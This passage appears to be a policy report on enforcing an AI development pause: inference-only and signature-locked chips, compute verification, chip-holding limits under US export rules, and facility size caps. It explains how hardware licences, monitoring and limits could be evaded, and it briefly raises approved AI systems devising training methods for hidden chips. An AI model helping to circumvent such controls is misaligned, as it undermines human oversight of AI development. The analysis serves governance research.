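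A designer could therefore make a chip worse at training by reducing its memory or slowing its links to other chips. The designer could not just remove the circuits for the backward pass, because that pass consists mostly of the same kind of multiplication as inference. A chip that can load any weights and multiply by them will retain some ability to train, and an owner could make up for its weakness by using more chips. Holliday says inference-only chips would restrict certain operations needed for training and could also refuse to run unapproved models. The second restriction, which controls the weights a chip can load, is probably the stronger one.

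### Fixed weights and approved-model locks

The most restrictive design builds an approved model's weights into the chip's circuits. Such a chip cannot train new models, because training changes the weights and nobody can rewire a finished chip. The design also has a commercial advantage, because the chip would not have to fetch its weights from memory.

Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen write that chips that cannot train new models already exist, although they name no product and give no performance figures. Buyers have had little reason to want these chips, because developers replace frontier models so often that the chips would soon be out of date. A pause on new models would make them a better investment.

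Fixed weights would also prevent developers from correcting a model's faults. If someone found a way to make the model help with a cyberattack, its developer could filter requests with separate software but could not retrain the model on the chip. The model could look up recent events but could not learn anything new while the chip was in use. A hospital could not use the same chip for translation one day and medical images the next unless the approved model did both well.

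Large models would also need many different chips. A trillion weights stored at 4 bits each take up 4 trillion bits, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors. If each bit needed one transistor, the weights alone would fill 50 chips of that size, each with its own pattern and photomasks. Denser storage would reduce the number of chips, but a manufacturer would still have to make a new set for each approved model.

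An approved-model lock is more flexible. The chip could load different models, but only if their weights carried a valid digital signature from a regulator. Any change to the weights would invalidate the signature, so a chip with a working lock would not run a newly trained model.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a related design in which chips also need a licence to keep running, as in the Compute Pause Button. The chip generates a random number, and the regulator uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. A circuit on the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the wiring so that no software update can replace it. The number is 128 bits long, so it is very unlikely to repeat, and an old licence almost certainly won't work again. If a million chips each had a thousand blocks, and every block were licensed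 separately twice a day for five years, the chance that a new number would match any old one would be at most about 1 in 10²⁵.

A model lock could use the same kind of signature to check weights instead of licences. The regulator could then replace a faulty model without replacing the chip. But whoever held the secret key would decide which models everyone could run, and anyone who stole it could approve a forbidden one. Companies that now adapt models to their own needs would need approval for each version.

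Both designs would also need protection against misuse of their other circuits. Language models work out which earlier words matter by multiplying numbers that represent different parts of the text, so the chip needs circuits that can multiply numbers other than the approved weights. If owners could load their own numbers into those circuits, they might be able to train models on the chip. Testers would have to measure how much training a chip could do this way before a treaty could classify it as inference-only.

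### Could inference-only chips still help with training?

Some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference depend on whether companies use it mainly to serve customers or to train models in their own laboratories.

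Suppose a developer generates ten attempts for each one it trains on. Each word generated takes about 2 calculations per weight, and each word used for training takes about 6. Generating the attempts then takes 20 calculations for every 6 used to adjust the weights, or 77% of the total. A developer that could move this work to inference-only chips would need training-capable chips for only the remaining 23%. Pre-training involves no such attempts, so it would still need as many training-capable chips as before.

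How much an inference-only chip would help with training depends on whether it can run the updated model, because after each adjustment to the weights, the next attempts should come from the new weights.

| Chip design | Can it run a newly trained model? | How it could help secret training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak at training, but accepts any weights | Yes | By generating every round of attempts |
| Approved-model lock | Not while the lock holds | By generating attempts and text with approved models |
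| Fixed weights | No | By generating attempts and text with one model |

Chips that run only approved models could still generate text for training another model on hidden hardware. This would probably help a lagging developer catch up with the approved models more than it would help anyone surpass them. A chip that accepts any weights would be much more useful to a violator, so slow links and small memory are not enough to make a chip inference-only.

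Systems could also become more capable during the hardwired pause without any change to their weights. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level performance if it uses enough computation when answering. It can try a problem many times, reason at greater length or work through a series of steps with software tools. Since factories would keep making inference-only chips, users would have increasing computing power for these methods.

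AI systems could also keep looking for better ways to train their successors. Holliday points out that inference-only chips would prevent AI systems as well as people from training new models. But an approved model could design a more efficient training method for someone to use on hidden chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers screening all prompts, tool use and answers for forbidden research. Because such research could take relatively few chips, the screening would have to cover virtually every relevant cluster to be reliable. Inference-only chips would then lose one of their advantages, which is that owners could use them with little supervision.

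### Policing the old chips

Until the phase-out was complete, the pause would depend on verifying what training-capable chips were doing. Barnett hopes inspectors could distinguish training from inference without seeing everything a company runs. If they could not, governments might have to open all their workloads to inspection, or switch the chips off and let a rival confirm it. Switching them off would give up the economic benefits of inference that the hardwired pause is meant to preserve.

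Inspectors do not yet have a proven method. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three, and its author would want at least one of them before relying on such checks:

- Operators could prove that declared work accounted for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory, leaving little room for training.
- Inspectors could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase the progress of a secret training run.
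- Inspectors could repeat some of the calculations and compare the answers, so that almost no hidden data could leave the chips. The author's standard is less than 0.01% of their output capacity.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

Fithian agrees that the tools are unfinished, but he argues that a violation would be too large to hide easily. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for "probably four to six months" at the Stargate site in Texas. Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen expect a model significantly beyond Astra to take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, a violator would have to convince inspectors that the chips were doing something else.

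If Astra's chips were H100s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, Fithian's estimate would imply a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips would have done more computation. Neither figure comes from OpenAI.

The argument is strongest for chips at declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expected a census to miss about a million H100-equivalents of the stock at the end of 2025. If one government controlled those chips, they would be enough for a run of Astra's size. Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 suggest the two are closer, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.8 million for China, counting smuggled chips.

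A long pause would also give people time to find more efficient training methods. The next table starts from 100,000 chips and shows how many a violator would need to repeat the Astra run if efficiency improved at different rates.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | About 33,000 | About 11,000 |
| 1.5 times | About 13,000 | About 1,700 |
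| 2 times | About 3,100 | About 100 |
| 3 times | About 400 | 2 |

The last row uses the slowest rate in the range that Barnett cites for recent years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, and no rate is certain to hold for a decade. Repeating the Astra run would also only match an existing model, and surpassing that model would take more chips. Still, at a twofold improvement each year, inspectors would be looking for clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary office building by the end of a ten-year pause.

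Hidden chips would not wear out fast enough to solve this problem. If 10% of a million hidden chips failed each year, about 350,000 would still work after ten years. A decade-long pause therefore depends on finding most of the hidden chips early and on slow progress in training methods. Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen warn that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census, and that cheating could become easier to hide as training grows more efficient.

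### Why replace the chips at all?

If inspectors could verify that chips were doing only inference, governments could in principle keep making ordinary chips and monitor their use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a reason not to, using the example of an agreement in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Each country's computing power keeps growing even while both obey the rules, so a country that later breaks the agreement in secret can reach the level at which development stopped sooner than it could have at the start.

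Under a hardwired pause, most of that growth would be in chips that a violator could not use for training. This would also limit the compute overhang when the pause ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ended.

The type of inference-only chip also affects the overhang. If governments ended the pause and approved a new model, owners of chips with approved-model locks could immediately run it on a large stock of hardware. Chips with fixed weights could not run it, so manufacturers would have to build new chips first.

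### Objections to a pause

In a post on 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, more than America's lead over China allows. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, but resume cautiously if China refused.

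The hardwired pause answers only part of Amodei's objection. Fithian and his colleagues examine whether a pause would work technically, but they assume that both countries want one. Holliday says political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan. He thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China. Fithian says that other countries could slow a superpower that refused to join, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than reaching an agreement.

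Even governments that joined willingly might later be tempted to leave. Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen reply that countries deal with each other repeatedly, so a country that cheated for an immediate gain could lose more in the long run if the agreement collapsed. They see the containment of nuclear weapons as a reason to try, but concede that leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience to cooperate for so long.

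The authors accept that their plan would slow the advance of AI, since that is its purpose. They are more concerned that the companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolists, because no new frontier models would compete with them. Governments would therefore need to regulate these companies' market power. Fixed-weight chips could make this problem worse, because customers would have to buy new hardware to switch to another company's model.

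A pause would also leave existing models in use, with whatever dangers they pose. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a laboratory that pauses while its computing power continues to grow. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the model's measure of accumulated risk while the laboratory waits, but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. If the same pause begins after about 13 months, when the laboratory has a more dangerous model, it adds more risk than it later removes. These results depend on the model's assumptions and do not describe a ten-year pause between countries, but they are a reason for regulators to be cautious about which models they approve, especially if manufacturers will build the weights into chips that run for years.

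## Limiting how many chips a country or company may hold

Anyone drafting a limit on chip holdings first has to decide which country or company each chip counts against. The company that owns a chip, the company that rents it and the building that houses it may be in three different countries.

### Ownership, location and use

A rule can count a chip against the limit of its owner, its user or the country where it is located. The Chinese internet company Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asian data centres from the American company Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If all the chips are in one host country, a Chinese company is renting chips that an American company owns in a third country.

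| Rule | Country charged | Company charged | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | B, the United States | Oracle | Tencent's use of the chips |
| Location | C, the host | None, unless the rule names the site's operator | Chips that Oracle owns or Tencent rents elsewhere |
| Use | A, China | Tencent | Chips that Oracle owns and rents to others |

If each country could hold 150,000 chips and already had 80,000, the lease would put the United States over its limit under an ownership rule, the host under a location rule, and China under a use rule. In each case, the other two countries would still have room for 70,000 more chips each.

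Ownership is the easiest of the three to check because it changes slowly and leaves purchase records. But a cap based on ownership would count most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use toward their cloud suppliers' limits.

The location of chips matters most to governments that worry about a crisis, because a host country can seize the chips on its territory. In 2025, American officials required approved foreign data centres to have procedures for preventing seizure. Inspectors can check where chips are by visiting the site.

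The number of chips a country or company uses is closest to what a limit on frontier AI is meant to restrain, but it is the hardest to measure. A company that rents 100,000 chips for three months can do as much calculation as one that rents 25,000 for a year. Both average 25,000 over the year, so the rule would have to specify whether it caps the average or the peak. An inspector would need billing records, because rentals can change from one hour to the next.

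### The AI Diffusion Framework

In its last week in office, the Biden administration made the most complete attempt at national limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for some buyers. It divided countries into three groups, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* calls tiers.

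| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No national limit |
| 2 | All countries outside the other two tiers, including India, Israel and Brazil | A national allowance |
| 3 | Macau and more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Presumption of refusal |

Each country in the middle tier could receive 790 million TPP (the American measure of computing performance) from 2025 to 2027, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). That came to about 50,000 H100s. A country that signed an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security could receive up to twice as much. Once a country had used its allowance, the bureau would refuse further applications.

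The allowance left out chips exported before 2025 and small orders, so it did not cap all the chips in a country. Small orders needed no licence if the buyer received no more than about 1,700 H100s in a calendar year. The White House expected universities and medical institutions to place many of these orders (*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Ten unrelated buyers that each took the maximum for three years could have imported about 51,000 H100s, doubling their country's supply without using any of its allowance.

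Companies that met American security standards had separate limits:

- A company based in any country outside the third tier could apply for "national" status in each country where it wanted to operate. Its limit in each would rise from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027.
- A company based in the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" status. It could place up to 7% of its computing power in any one country outside the top tier, and up to 25% in all such countries together. American companies also had to keep at least half at home.

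The bureau explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips held by either kind of company did not count against the host country's allowance. One company with national status could therefore have held more than six times as many chips as its host country's basic allowance. Universal companies had no fixed ceiling because their limits were percentages of their worldwide stock. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in one middle-tier country.

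The framework thus counted chips toward national allowances by location and toward company limits by ownership. If Oracle had universal status and put Tencent's 100,000 chips in one middle-tier country, it would have needed about 1.4 million chips of the same kind worldwide to stay within the 7% limit, but the country's own allowance would have been unaffected. Approved companies also needed permission to train the most advanced models for customers based outside the top tier, although they could rent chips to those customers for inference.

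The bureau planned to enforce these limits mainly through records. Twice a year, approved companies would report the chips at each site, including any they had lost, scrapped or resold. Companies with national status would also list their customers and show that they could verify a chip's location, for example by signal timing. Officials could inspect records on site, and a company that did not comply could lose its status.

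This enforcement never began. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the framework. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, had told officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Officials produced a tiered draft of the promised replacement in March 2026, but the government withdrew the draft, and the original framework formally remained in the regulations until November 2026. The framework therefore provides a detailed model of national limits but no evidence of how well they would work.

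### Could sellers know when a country reached its limit?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thought national caps would be almost impossible to follow. In *Export Controls on AI Chips*, it argued that a seller could not know whether its next shipment would put a country over the limit unless a government body added up every company's sales. ITIF was responding to a version of the plan that exempted 20 countries, two more than the final rule.

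Under the final rule, the government would have done that counting. Each licence application had to state the shipment's total TPP and include a purchase order. The Bureau of Industry and Security also set up a public dashboard to show each country's allowance and how much of it the bureau had licensed. A seller could have checked how much was left without knowing what its competitors had sold.

Publishing how much of a country's cap remains would not settle disputes between sellers. ITIF imagined a country with an annual cap of 25,000 GPUs and three American companies that each applied to ship 10,000. Each company would see enough room for its own order, but the three orders together would exceed the cap. A central registry could reserve chips as applications arrived, giving the first two companies 10,000 each and the third 5,000. If a seller missed its delivery date, the registry could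 release its reservation to another seller, which would address ITIF's concern that unfilled orders would block other sales.

But the government would still have to choose how to divide the cap. First come, first served would reward the fastest applicant, while equal shares would give each company about 8,300 chips. ITIF was right that officials would be picking winners, even if they used a general rule.

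The framework was weaker on small orders. The annual limit of about 1,700 H100s applied to a buyer's combined purchases from all sellers, and no seller could see what the others had shipped. The bureau relied on buyers to certify that they were below the limit and to report when they reached it. A registry of every sale could have exposed false certificates, but it would have meant more paperwork for the small buyers whom the White House wanted to spare.

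An American registry would also miss chips that need no American licence. ITIF expected Chinese manufacturers to supply customers blocked by the caps, and noted that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A registry that covered both American and Chinese manufacturers would close this gap. Sellers could then check a country's remaining allowance, if manufacturers reported honestly and the registry also counted small orders.

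### The limits on H200 sales to China

The American terms for selling H200s to China limit purchases, not total holdings. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify to the Bureau of Industry and Security that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers for domestic use, it could ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

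This ceiling rises with American sales. It also applies to each product separately, so AMD's MI325X has its own ceiling. A Chinese company could stay within the terms while adding Huawei chips or renting computing power abroad.

American licences may also limit how many chips each buyer can get. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the licences were "understood to be up to 100,000 units apiece" and that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. But Reuters, cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together had approval for more than 400,000 H200s, an average of over 133,000 each. The limit may vary between companies, or the two reports may describe different stages of the licensing.

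If the figure of 100,000 per company is right, the ten Chinese companies that Reuters said had approval could together buy a million H200s. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the purchases would equal more than half of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates China had at the end of 2025.

Actual deliveries were much smaller. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then rose, and in the quarter ending on 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved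 H200 AI Chips To China*.

By then, Beijing's import restrictions had become tighter than Washington's export terms. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, a tenth of the reported allowance. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At the start of December 2026, American policy still allowed H200 sales to China, but Nvidia's sales forecast included none.

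The chips in Hong Kong show why a holdings limit has to cover stored hardware. A rule based on ownership would count them toward their owner's limit, and a rule based on location would count them toward Hong Kong's. A rule based on use would not count them until someone switched them on, so a country could build up a large stockpile without using any of its allowance.

### Subsidiaries and front companies

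A company with a limit of 100,000 chips could try to hold 500,000 through five subsidiaries. Rules usually prevent this by adding up the holdings of the whole corporate group. The framework did this for small orders by counting everything under the ultimate parent company. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited Chinese companies' purchases through foreign subsidiaries as a reason for requiring licences worldwide.

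Company registers and group accounts reveal ordinary subsidiaries, but front companies are harder to find because their real owners are hidden. The Commerce Department cleared a Chinese company called New Matrix to buy H200s, but the New York Times found its listed office empty, and the managers of the industrial park had no record of the company. According to Cybernews, corporate records connect its owners to a private equity firm that the US government restricted in 2024. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front, although nobody has proved it. Visiting the office before approving the purchase would at least have raised that suspicion earlier.

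### Leasing and cloud access

Renting gave Chinese companies a simpler way around limits on what they could buy. As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that American rules barred the export of chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but that it was unclear whether this covered renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that export controls did not apply to selling computing capacity as a service, because the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

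The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by basing the licence requirement on who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company whose ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. TechCrunch put the threshold at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

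The threshold is better suited to limiting training than inference because it applies to a single data centre or to linked data centres that share work. A company could rent 700 H100s at each of 100 unconnected sites without triggering it, and use those 70,000 chips to answer users' questions. If the company connected the sites to train one model, they would count as linked.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later starts renting to a restricted customer may need permission for chips it bought lawfully. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Tencent's lease from Oracle is far above the threshold, so the lease appears to need a licence unless the chips are for an exempt purpose.

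One exemption covers commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. To check whether it applies, an inspector would need to know what the chips are doing as well as who is renting them.

Lawyers disagree about whether the bureau has the authority for this. The bureau had supported a bill that would have expanded its powers over remote access, and WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that the bureau thought existing law was insufficient. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. An international agreement could avoid the dispute by counting rented capacity as part of a holding.

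According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has set its own limit, telling cloud companies that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and existing leases are exempt. A cloud company with 200,000 chips could still rent 98,000 to Chinese customers, and more if it expanded. Like the H200 ceiling, a percentage limit of this kind preserves a balance between customers without capping how much any of them can use.

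### Which records would reveal the user

Anyone enforcing a limit on a company's chips would have to identify which company benefits from them. Even complete sales records are not enough on their own.

| Method | How a company stays under its limit | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiaries | Each affiliate has its own allowance | Company registers, group accounts |
| Front company | A buyer with hidden owners holds the chips | Source of the purchase money, payroll, site visits |
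| Leasing | Another company keeps the title | Leases, payments, lists of future commitments |
| Cloud access through a reseller | Only the reseller appears in the data centre's accounts | The reseller's customer list and bills |
| Outsourced training | Another company trains the model and hands over the weights | Development contracts, transfers of weights |

The November rule requires suppliers to ask data centres for part of this information. If a data centre refuses, the supplier must assume that the data centre has a prohibited customer, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers companies that train models for restricted customers. Host governments may provide a separate check. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

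Customer lists can still be false, and a reseller in a country outside the agreement may refuse to show inspectors its records. Inspectors could compare a reseller's bills with the data centre's power use and network traffic. This would be practical for a lease of 100,000 chips, which few customers could afford, but much harder for thousands of small accounts that one company secretly controls. A corporate limit is therefore more likely to stop a large training run on rented chips than to limit a company's total use of inference.

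### A limit that also binds its author

American officials wrote these rules to keep the United States ahead. The White House described the framework as "keeping frontier training at home", and the framework set no ceiling on chips within the United States. The H200 terms let the American stock of each covered product grow at least twice as fast as China's legal purchases of it.

A mutual limit would also bind the United States. Seven American companies held nearly 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 300 times the framework's basic national allowance. A mutual limit would almost certainly be higher than that allowance, but enforcing it would require counting those chips and every domestic sale, neither of which appears in export licences.

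China would also want to check the American count. Washington could run its own licensing system and keep the results private, but a mutual limit would need a registry that neither side controlled. If the limit covered use, cloud companies in both countries would have to show their customer records to the other side's inspectors or to an auditor both governments trusted.

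## Limiting the size of a single computing facility

A limit on facility size prevents a company from gathering all its chips at one site, which a limit on chip holdings does not. The facility limit would be much less effective if developers learned to train models well over long-distance links.

### FLOP/s, chips or megawatts

A limit in FLOP/s directly restricts how fast a site can complete a training run, but inspectors have to identify the model of every chip. To check a limit on the number of chips, they need only a list of serial numbers, and a limit in megawatts is the easiest to check from outside the building. However, both of these limits allow more computing power as owners install better chips.

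Whether a limit applies to electrical power or computing capacity affects which sites would have to shrink. By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 megawatts of power capacity and the computing capacity of 818,000 H100 chips, while Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts and the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s. A 900-megawatt limit would force Amazon to shrink its site but wouldn't affect the Abilene site, which has more computing capacity.

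A limit in megawatts also has to specify how power is measured. Those figures are for IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment add 20% to 50%, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power might therefore need 130 megawatts at its peak but use about 90 on average.

Epoch AI estimates IT power from the size and number of a site's cooling units. At a Google data centre in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. It estimates that four in five of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the limit were 100 megawatts, an outside estimate of 120 megawatts would therefore justify an inspection but not prove a violation. Regulators could use estimated megawatts to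 choose which sites to inspect and then judge compliance in FLOP/s.

### Aguirre's two limits

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, wants to limit both total computation and computing speed. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes, in the chapter *How to not build AGI*, that no AI output should draw on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total and that no system should produce outputs at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers would report to a regulator once they reached 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

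The first limit restricts how much computation can go into creating a model, and the second restricts how fast the finished system can work. Aguirre believes that together they could probably prevent runaway development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human control. He calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, but prefers it as a backstop because regulators can measure and verify it. He argues that checking compliance would need the cooperation of only a handful of companies, because so few make the hardware.

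In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model's total computation includes every calculation that could have changed the output, from preparing the data to fine-tuning the model. If a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, its total includes the larger model's training too, so a developer could not avoid the limit by passing work through a chain of models. The total excludes failed trials that a person discards.

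Both limits apply to individual AI systems, not to whole facilities. A site with 300,000 H100s could comply by running several separate systems, each below 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The speed limit caps a site at about 100,000 H100s only if one system uses all the chips.

The appendixes also include a hardware rule that would require a cluster with fast internal links and a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, to get regular permission to keep calculating. A remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, would receive data on the cluster's use and could refuse permission. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes that monitoring start at a far lower level, just above 16 H100s.

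Under Aguirre's plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP and, within about a year, require them to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would then negotiate with China and other countries to create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could show that larger systems were safe.

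He concedes that better algorithms might soon make the limits useless. If frontier models improved as quickly as image-recognition systems did in one study he cites, developers could match a 10²⁷ FLOP model after five years with about 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which he would require only reporting. He also expects privacy objections and admits that the system would look much like nationalising computing.

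### How long a limited site would take

A facility limit alone delays a large run without forbidding it. The delay follows from the formula for the largest possible run:

**time = size of run ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that rate achieved)**

At 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about eight years.

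This assumes that every chip works on the run from start to finish, that the 40% already allows for breakdowns, and that no other site helps. If the chips achieved only 30%, the larger site would need about 390 days. The number format matters more, because Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast. Newer chips shorten the run further:

| Chip and number format | Trillion operations per second | Time with 100,000 chips | Time with 10,000 chips |
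|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 290 days | 8 years |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 146 days | 4 years |
| Google TPUv7, 8-bit | About 4,550 | 64 days | 1.7 years |
| Nvidia R200, 8-bit | About 17,500 | 17 days | 165 days |

All four rows assume 40% utilization, which may be optimistic for the faster chips, since they spend more of their time waiting for data. Even so, under a limit of 10,000 chips, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take most of a decade on H100s but less than six months on R200s. A limit in 8-bit FLOP/s would instead allow a site only about a ninth as many R200s as H100s.

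A regulator can also set the limit according to how long it wants a training run to take. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP to take at least two years, each site could have no more than about 40,000 H100s if developers trained with 16-bit numbers, or 20,000 if they used 8-bit numbers.

### The largest sites today

The biggest facilities already far exceed all of these limits. Epoch AI's records at the end of November 2026 put five sites above 750,000 H100-equivalents:

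| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days at 40% of its rated 8-bit speed. But companies often divide a site among several customers and tasks. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2.

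Sites grow quickly enough to complicate inspections. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a site could more than double between annual inspections. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimated Colossus 2's capacity at about 946 megawatts in early November and 300 megawatts more at the end of the month.

A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would affect many sites besides the top five. About two dozen sites in Epoch AI's records had passed that size by early June 2026, including one in China and one in Malaysia. Every operating site in the records had more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI looks for large sites.

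To meet a limit of 100,000, SpaceXAI would have to remove or switch off 93% of the computing power at Colossus 2. Moving the excess would require 14 more sites of about 85 megawatts each. At Epoch AI's average of $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utilities, the sites would cost about $14 billion, and the excess chips would generate no revenue until the sites were ready.

Governments could instead exempt existing sites, but the companies that own them would keep an advantage that no newcomer could legally match. They could also let an owner divide a site into separate clusters by removing the links between them. That would be far cheaper, but the owner could reverse it by reconnecting the cables, so inspectors would have to keep monitoring the network.

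### Where one site ends

Any limit per site gives companies a reason to present one site as two. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, and share a hardware owner or an operator, even if no network connects them. That definition works for a database, but if it were a legal rule, a company could evade it by putting the next building 11 kilometres away or selling it to a partner.

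Large sites with different owners already stand side by side. Epoch AI lists Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene separately from a Microsoft expansion there, which it expects to reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2027. It also found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the Ohio business park where it was studying Meta's Prometheus. A limit that added neighbouring sites together would penalise competitors for building in the same place, but one that counted each owner separately would let two partners run one huge cluster.

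A better test is whether the chips can work together. Executive Order 14110 used a version of this test. It counted machines joined by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, but only inside a single data centre, so two buildings joined by fibre could have avoided being counted together. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also counts linked data centres that share work.

A shared substation, gas plant or grid agreement suggests that two buildings have the same developer. Air-quality permits often name the owner and show the planned buildings. A shared cooling plant physically connects buildings and indicates their combined size. But separate tenants can share all of this equipment without exchanging any data.

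Network links are stronger evidence that two buildings are training a model together. Training across buildings requires them to exchange far more data than answering customers' questions does, so a thick bundle of fibre between them would suggest joint training. Satellites cannot detect buried cable, so inspectors would have to enter the buildings or obtain records from whoever laid it. They could also compare the buildings' power readings. Chips in one training run work in step, so two sites that repeatedly started, paused and restarted together would probably be training the same model. An operator could disguise the pattern by giving idle chips other work.

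Contracts can show who controls a pair of sites when the equipment does not, but they are often secret. Regulators could presume that neighbouring buildings with the same user or a fast link form one site unless the operator proves otherwise. Inspectors would then not have to prove how a company used its chips, but the rule would burden some operators who had done nothing wrong.

### Limits on data-centre building

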